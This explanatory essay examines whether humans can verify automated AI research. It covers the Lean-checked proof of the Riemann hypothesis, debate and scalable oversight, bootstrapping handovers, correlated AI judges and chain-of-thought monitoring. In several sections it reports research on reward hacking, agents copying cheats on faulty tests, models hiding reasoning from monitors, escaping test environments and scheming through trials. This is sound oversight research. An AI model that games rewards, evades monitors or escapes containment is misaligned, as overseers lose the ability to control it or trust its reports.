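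The schoolchild can check Cole's factors without trusting him, knowing how he found them or being able to find them. A superhuman mathematician's factors would be just as easy to check. If all AI research could be checked this way, its volume and difficulty would matter much less.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading a line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would take about 23 years, and according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), nobody has read the whole proof.

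Mathematicians usually take months to check a significant proof (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the Lean and Mathlib communities were able to certify it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries. If the list already contains "A" and "if A, then B", the next entry may be "B". This definition makes it possible to check a proof without redoing the work of finding it, because a proof checker only has to go down the list and confirm that every entry obeys the rules. The check doesn't depend on where the proof is heading, so the last step is no harder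 to check than the first.

The checker is a program, so it could contain a bug. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding faults in the kernel during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a fault instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. As a precaution, Lean users run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

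Two of the checkers that the communities ran on Alpöge's proof come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote one of these checkers under Breitner's close supervision. Claude's proof thus passed a checker that Claude had written. This is less circular than it sounds, because Lean's official kernel had checked the proof that the new checker was sound. People still have to assume that set theory is consistent and that the software running the checkers works.

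Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on his university's computers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Nobody had to work out whether it followed the original argument, because it proved exactly the same statements and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

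### What people still had to read

Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given, so someone has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, asserting that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, so the statement is false.

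People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Writing down something true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only one of the corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

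The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. Its formal statement takes a few lines, using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, and experts had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. Rubinstein also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could add the hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

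Other statements take much more reading to check. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when the post on Xena appeared, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Still, a specialist can read those lines without having to read the proof.

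Until recently, few researchers had the time to put their work into this form. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took around 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI can now do the work of making its own mathematics checkable, which is a serious point in the optimists' favour.

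### Certainty without understanding

In August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. After Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein has started writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

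The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a proof lacks most of what people want from one, because a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp, share and build on. The theorem is still true, though, and someone who only wants to use it needs nothing more than the certificate.

Understanding a proof matters when circumstances change, because someone who understands it can often tell which nearby claims are also true and which of its assumptions are unnecessary. A certificate alone does not give a research director the understanding that oversight requires, or much help in deciding what to try next.

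Mathematicians can also come to understand an AI's proof later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement, that human experts have managed to understand. Mathematicians can wait because a true theorem does no harm in the meantime.

### How much of AI research has a cheap check

Most AI research produces measurements or programs, not theorems. People can still check many of these results without redoing the work, but they have to assume more than they would when checking a proof.

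| Claim | What people can check | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| New code trains models faster | The running time, and whether the outputs match | The gain survives in a full-sized run |
| A new model is more capable | Its benchmark score | The benchmark measures the ability that matters |
| An experimental result is real | Whether another team gets it too | The teams do not share a mistake |
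| A model can solve unfamiliar problems | Its answers to hidden questions | Later problems will resemble them |
| A program has a certain property | A formal proof | The property is the right one, and the proof describes the program that runs |

Work on training speed comes closest to factoring. Much of the work in training a model is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an agent writes a faster program for this. To check the program's answer for A × B, a reviewer can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with the program's answer multiplied by the same column. If the answer is wrong, each random column exposes the error at least half the time, so the chance that 20 columns all miss it is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 checks together take about six billion multiplications,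 compared with about a trillion for the standard method of multiplying the matrices.

The reviewer doesn't need to know how the fast program works. But real training code rounds its numbers, so two correct programs can give slightly different answers, and someone has to decide which differences are too small to matter over weeks of training.

A benchmark score is also easy to confirm, and simple statistics can expose a weak claim. Suppose the team with the long-proofs idea raises its score from 70% to 72% on a test of 500 problems. If the two scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so luck could easily explain the gain. The test would need around 4,100 problems for a two-point gain to be twice the standard error. But statistics would not reveal whether the model had merely learned the quirks of the test.

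Replication requires redoing an experiment, but not the search that led to it. If agents tried 150 methods, another team could repeat only the best one, for less than 1% of the cost. A fresh run would also correct for the luck that helped that method come first. Replication is impractical for the largest experiments, because hardly anyone will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to repeat a training run.

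Hidden questions guard against memorised answers. Tao describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. For seven of the ten problems in its second batch, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable answer. Keeping the problems secret made the test fairer, but experts still had to referee the answers.

Hidden tests, like the hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's August study, also lose their value if developers use them too often. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

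Formal proof can cover some software. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon's cloud division uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a simplified version of Cedar, then run that version and the production code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The connection between the proof and the production code therefore depends on ordinary testing. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a similar compromise in a web application written entirely in Lean, where proofs covered a few properties and test suites covered much of the rest.

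Nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to prove that a trained network is honest. Proofs look more useful for the software around the network. For example, a company could prove that the program controlling an agent's internet access follows its rules. Such a proof might have helped prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environments in July, although it would not have closed a gap in another program.

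Easy checks also speed up the research that people are trying to follow, because developers can use them as training signals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI.

### A claim that no test settles

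Suppose a company's AI researchers conclude that a new model will behave well in situations it has not encountered. One counterexample would disprove this, and checking it may be as easy as multiplying two factors to confirm their product. There is no equivalent way to show that the conclusion is true.

Mathematicians can prove claims about infinitely many cases. Fermat's Last Theorem covers every positive whole number, and the proof checker Lean can check a proof of it because "whole number" has an exact definition. "Behave well" has no exact definition, so we can't prove in the same way that a model will always behave well. Testing every case is also infeasible, since a model that reads 100,000 different tokens could receive 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

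People therefore have to argue that the untested situations resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter, and judging that argument is a fuzzy task.

Some research remains easy to check. A company can ask AI agents to search for situations where a model misbehaves, and people can often confirm each discovery from a short transcript. This is a good way to find faults for developers to fix. But when the agents stop finding faults, people can't tell from the transcripts whether the model has none left or the agents have run out of ideas.

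### What laboratories can test

Most sciences fall between the Riemann hypothesis and this claim about a new model, in that they have no proof checker but can run experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on July interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, concludes that AI agents have made ideas abundant, while testing them remains slow and expensive.

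In one example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and an AI agent called Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. Peltz could find out that the agent had chosen well without matching its judgment, but he needed a laboratory to do so, and tests on cells could not show how the drugs would affect a patient.

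Testing is much slower when each idea needs its own long investigation. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist put the same explanation at the top of a list of five within two days. Penadés could recognise the right answer at once because his team had already done the experiments, but to anyone else it would have been one of five plausible ideas.

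Automated laboratories may help, but according to the Google DeepMind interviews, they suit only some fields, and cells still take time to grow. The data can also mislead. Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist, writes in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Lean let Claude try any approach without risking a false proof. A biologist who tests thousands of ideas lacks this protection because some will appear to work by chance.

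Capabilities research resembles Peltz's work, and its experiments often take days instead of months. Predicting how a model will behave in new situations is more like predicting a drug's effect on patients from its effect on cells. Medicine handles that problem by running gradually larger trials, but a scheming model, unlike a drug, could behave well until the trials were over.

### How boards and funders oversee experts

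People regularly oversee experts they cannot match. Hospital boards are responsible for operations they could not perform, and research council officials fund physics they could not do. People might oversee superhuman AI researchers in the same way, but boards and funders depend heavily on rival experts, liability and track records, and these checks are only partly available for AI systems.

A funder can send a proposal to the applicant's competitors, who know the field and have little reason to overlook a flaw. A distinguished board without such experts may be of little use. The board of Theranos, an American blood-testing company, included two former US secretaries of state but could not tell that its technology did not work as promised. Insiders and outside experts raised doubts, and the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the problems in 2015. A company can ask a rival's AI model for a second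 opinion, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Human experts make different ones, though they may struggle to follow research more advanced than their own.

Liability gives experts a personal reason to be careful. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge may lose her licence and her savings. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose, though its developer can be sued. That gives the company a reason to check the system's work, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires someone to trace the cause. The developer can also retrain or withdraw the system. Whether that prospect would make the system more careful depends on its goals, which are often what people are trying to find out.

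Of the ways to judge research without redoing it, track records carry over best to AI. Google DeepMind reports that because AI can now write polished proposals, funders can no longer use polish to tell good ones from bad, and that some people want funders to rely more on an applicant's history. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. An AI agent can build up a history much faster than a scientist can. If reviewers checked 10,000 of its results and found 50 wrong, they would know its error rate on that kind of work better than they know most colleagues'.

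One model's track record may not predict how its successor will behave. The record also covers only work whose results somebody could check. An agent with an excellent record of fixing training code has not shown that it can judge whether the next model is safe.

Boards and funders can also tolerate mistakes. A research council that supports 100 projects expects many to fail and loses only the money, and a board can usually replace a bad chief executive. But a company that lets AI researchers decide whether their successor is safe may be unable to reverse a bad decision.

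## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

If people can't check all the research themselves, AI systems might check it for them. A company could have a model it trusts assess the next one and, if that model passed, have it assess its own successor. People would examine the first model thoroughly, and each checker would be almost as capable as the system it checked. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and it is the most ambitious attempt to make up for the checking that people can't do. The argument's fifth premise is that AI checkers and automatic tests will not make up for it.

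### Aligning each generation with the last

The first trusted system is called an alignment "minimum viable product" (MVP), a term that comes from a 2022 proposal by Jan Leike. In business, an MVP is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People would have to align only that system, which could then help align more capable ones.

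OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help the team judge the automated researcher's work and search for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its methods caught them.

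OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, which is evidence about the company's priorities more than about the plan's merits.

Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay that an alignment MVP is the right target because it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier. Such a system could also keep alignment research from falling behind automated capabilities research. Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, since people judge experiments fairly well. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on the checking methods, until those methods were good enough to check the conceptual work that people judge badly.

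At that point, people could still evaluate the research as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later stage when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the research's safety or quality.

OpenAI still has a version of this plan. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company is building an automated AI researcher and will use it to work on alignment while gradually assembling safety cases for more capable models. The 2023 plan was for an automated *alignment* researcher. A general AI researcher could speed up capabilities research just as easily, so the new plan depends more on how OpenAI chooses to use the researcher.

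In the version that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each assessment has to cover whether the next agent is scheming. If that agent will help assess its own successor, someone must also estimate whether people and their tools will still be able to judge its research. The chain of assessments would break if nobody could evaluate an agent's work, even if the agent were honest.

### How a weaker judge could check a stronger system

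Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors, often with help from other AI systems. One method is decomposition, which breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. Suppose a long argument has ten main steps, each rests on ten smaller steps, and each smaller step rests on ten claims that take a judge one minute each to check. Checking all 1,000 claims would take almost 17 hours, but several people or AI systems can share the work.

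Debate could let a human judge check a long argument in a minute. One AI defends the argument and another attacks it. The critic has to name the main step it considers wrong, then the smaller step within it, then the specific claim, and the judge checks only that claim. The judge could therefore rule on an argument far too long to read, provided the critic finds any flaw it contains.

Some arguments are hard to split into parts that can be checked separately. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate and decomposition can handle a safety assessment that combines correct results badly. Carlsmith imagines a huge team of untrained online workers evaluating a new string theory paper. Dividing the paper among them, or letting them listen to AI systems debate it, would probably not help much. But he points out that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, whose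 work is much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

Weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of Anthropic's April experiment, depends on the stronger model learning the right lesson despite the weaker judge's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), researchers in the original 2023 experiments trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance, even though it was trained to reproduce the weaker model's labels, mistakes included. A plausible explanation is that it already had the relevant knowledge and needed the labels mainly to identify the task.

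The effect is fragile. The same paper cites experiments in which too many labels from the weak model wiped out the benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the data changed, the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisor. Its proposed method, which uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each, did over 30% better than other methods on such data. Changed data is a serious problem for bootstrapping, because each new generation of AI will face situations that the last one did not.

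### How well debate works

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment with a simpler kind of AI help than debate. People answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it, so even an unreliable helper can be useful.

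Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that the first experiments with debate, which used short exchanges, failed to make judges more accurate. Their own experiments tested 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the answers. Random guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is a poor basis for approving a frontier model. But the experiment was designed so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, and the debate was only about 600 words long.

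Weaker AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels with weighted voting raised people's accuracy further, to 65.3%, while larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate. These results complicate bootstrapping, which depends on debate working for AI judges because people can't judge everything.

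*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why results vary so much. The researchers paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique provided almost all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the company might also save money by stopping after one.

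Those experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used it to train a model. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker one decided, without an answer key, whether each solution deserved a reward. The solver's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem.

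The researchers then added a critic that earned its own reward by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability is worth more than the extra two points. Without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had begun to fall, so nobody would know when to stop the training.

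When critiques had no length limit, the critic also learned to win almost every debate by writing long ones, which the judge tended to favour. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training is likely to produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers add some restriction of this kind. When they used a weaker judge, the critic often bluffed successfully, although letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. These experiments used mathematics problems, which each have one right answer. On tasks without a clear right answer, a judge would find it much harder to tell a good objection from one that only sounds good.

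### When the gap between judge and judged grows

Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. A judge of superhuman research might be much further behind the AI it is checking. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to measure how oversight changes as the difference in ability increases. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven.

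In one study, language models played four games in which one model oversees another. The overseer had to judge a debate, identify the liar in the party game Mafia, find a deliberate flaw in a program, or keep an AI from escaping in a role-play. From the results, the study estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points higher than its own, assuming the best possible number of intermediate generations.

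| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

A judge in the debate game would be right 50% of the time by guessing, so the much higher figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. That decline is more likely to apply to current systems than the exact percentages are. The percentages probably mean little for current systems because the games were simple, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers had told the models to deceive.

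Greater ability also helped different sides in different games. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. In the game involving flaws in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. A company that can choose how to check its models should therefore prefer tasks like debate, where greater ability helps the overseer most.

Engels and colleagues used the same ratings to work out when intermediate generations help. Suppose the task favours the overseer so strongly that it has an 800-point advantage over a system of equal ability. If the system it oversees is 800 points more capable, the two are evenly matched. Now suppose ability is worth the same to both sides and the company covers those 800 points in *n* equal steps, with each generation overseeing the next. The chance that every step succeeds is

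[1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − 800)/400))]^*n*

| Steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 78% |

Bootstrapping is attractive mainly because each step is safer when it is smaller. But after about five steps, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally able system, intermediate generations would not help at all. In that case, one step would succeed 1% of the time, and two steps slightly less often.

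### Ten handovers in a row

Call a handover sound if the trusted system correctly assesses a successor that really is safe to trust. If each handover is sound with probability 0.95, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If each handover has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole chain has about a 90% chance. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each handover would need about a 99.5% chance.

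Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of this as a half-life. If each handover has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance of an unbroken chain drops to one half after 13 or 14 handovers. At 0.99, it takes 69. For a company that hands over every three months, the half-life is less than three and a half years at 0.95 and more than 17 years at 0.99.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real handovers. To estimate them from its own record, a company would need a way to verify that each handover had succeeded, and even a good record would take a long time to be informative. Ten successes in a row would happen about 60% of the time if each handover had a 0.95 chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each had a 0.99 chance, so a company with that record could barely tell which figure applied.

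Optimists can reply that later systems may repair earlier errors. A more capable model might notice that its predecessor's honesty test was measuring politeness, and correct it. Let *s* be the chance that the current system is sound and *r* the chance that the next handover repairs an existing flaw. After that handover, the chance is

0.95*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)

If *r* is 0.5, the tenth successor is sound about 91% of the time instead of 60%. Even if *r* is 0.1, the figure is 73%.

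Repair works well for ordinary errors but poorly for the errors people fear most, because it requires that the flaw do no irreversible harm first and that the flawed system still help to find it. An unintentional mistake in a test may well meet both conditions. But a scheming system might sabotage the repair, and as Bowkis and colleagues stress, a company that trusts an over-optimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone corrects it.

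The simple multiplication can also mislead when the handovers are not independent or not equally reliable. Suppose they all rely on one method, which has a 5% chance of never working and a 95% chance of always working. The probability of ten sound handovers in a row is then 95%, because they all succeed or fail together. If the gap instead widened with each generation, the probability of a sound handover might start at 99% and fall by one percentage point each time, reaching 90% at the tenth. The chance that all ten were sound would then be 57%. The 60% figure is therefore not a forecast, but the calculation shows that a check that sounds reliable may be far too weak to use ten times in succession.

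### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A company could have several AI systems assess each new model and proceed only if they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

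When AI judges make the same mistakes, weak evidence can look strong. Hossain and colleagues used ten AI judges to compare two sets of answers and found that the judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Counting every vote as independent would have shown a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a more careful test found none.

Methods in which AI advisers talk to each other need particular care. The mathematical model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a judge will almost always accept an answer that both advisers agree on. This is sensible for a judge who knows less than the advisers, but it means the judge will also accept nearly every mistake they share.

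AI systems can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

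Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see one another's earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' instructions and training were the same in both cases, so testing one agent by itself would have been a very misleading guide to how the team would behave.

Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. The record may have shown them how to pass the test by cheating, as well as what the team would tolerate. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. Among agents that saw a warning, 20% cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, compared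 with 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the problems were in programming. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the set-up. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. The rate was only 39% when a fresh agent took over with just the first agent's notes.

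The agents that copied cheats were doing the work rather than checking it, so checkers may not copy one another's verdicts as readily. Still, a company could guard against both problems with little effort by starting each checker afresh and hiding the others' verdicts until it has given its own. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. None of these measures would remove mistakes that the checkers share because of their training.

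### Reading a model's reasoning

Checking an AI system is easier if the checker can see how the system reached its answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, one AI reads the reasoning that another writes while it works and flags signs that the other intends to misbehave. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, showed that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, in this way. A weaker model can do this because a plan to cheat is much easier to read in plain English than to infer from finished code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading companies, recommended more work on the method but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour.

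OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to find out whether its alignment training works. According to Pachocki, if developers reward a model only for its results and never for the reasoning it writes along the way, training gives it no direct reason to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look presentable.

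Pachocki now says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the distinction between the text they supervise and the text they leave alone has become less clear. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor has less to read.

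The second reason runs against OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated that lack of control as a safeguard. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had already warned that changes in training, or simply larger models, might weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, and they developed tests to track how well it works. In one kind of test, researchers change something about a task and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour.

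Measurements of OpenAI's newer models support Pachocki's view. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6 Astra, monitoring was substantially less effective for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could do much more without written reasoning and had much better control over what it wrote. The commentary also discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. This is a small step towards the unreadable reasoning in *AI 2027*, although some people read too much into it, according to the commentary.

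Pachocki also considers Astra significantly better aligned than Sol. A better-aligned model can still have more undetected misbehavior if the monitor catches a smaller share of it. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 9, while a newer model misbehaves in only 5 of 10,000 and the monitor catches 3. Caught incidents fall by two-thirds, but missed incidents double from one to two. A company that judged its progress by the incidents it caught would see a large improvement and overlook that increase.

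Pachocki does not think the problem is insurmountable. He hopes that OpenAI can make reasoning easier to monitor once it better understands how training objectives affect one another. He also wants to monitor both the written reasoning and the network's internal activity. The internal monitors could keep working when a model writes little or nothing. But to find out how much they miss, developers would need examples of misbehaviour identified in some other way, and those will be harder to collect as the written reasoning becomes less informative.

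He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. This can happen only if companies hold back their next model when they lack that confidence.

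## What developers say and the rules proposed for slowing down

The argument's sixth premise is that developers will continue automated research even when they can no longer check it. Only a few companies could do this. They have written at length about what worries them and when they would stop, and in July 2026 one of them stopped part of its work.

### The developers' own warnings

In its September report on the research intern, OpenAI said it does not "yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. It said it could not assume that safety work would keep up, and it promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not safeguard. On the same day, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until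 the companies share safety standards. However, "much longer" is vague enough to allow maximum speed today, and two people who agreed with the sentence could disagree about whether the time had already run out.

Anthropic described three possible futures in its June essay. In the first, progress levels off, which Anthropic considers unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has slowed yet. In the second, which Anthropic thinks is where things are heading, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, so a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly supervise a "virtual lab" that the systems run. Anthropic is least certain about alignment here. The models might solve the problem, or be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't, or the occasional misbehaviour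 of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people might fail to build the tools that would tell them which of these was happening, which is very close to the conclusion of the argument.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was more definite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would still seem fast. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. METR's review of Anthropic in the following months described AI's role more modestly, as mainly assisting, but good assistance can also speed up research.

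Many employees share the worry. On 28 July, people at the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki, Amodei and Jack Clark. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not call for a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone.

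Some employees have since become more alarmed. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, so the report is better evidence that a serious internal dispute exists than of how many people are involved.

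Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but would not limit automated research, which is an internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### Why they carry on

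Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. Later, people may need powerful, aligned AI to stop other AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

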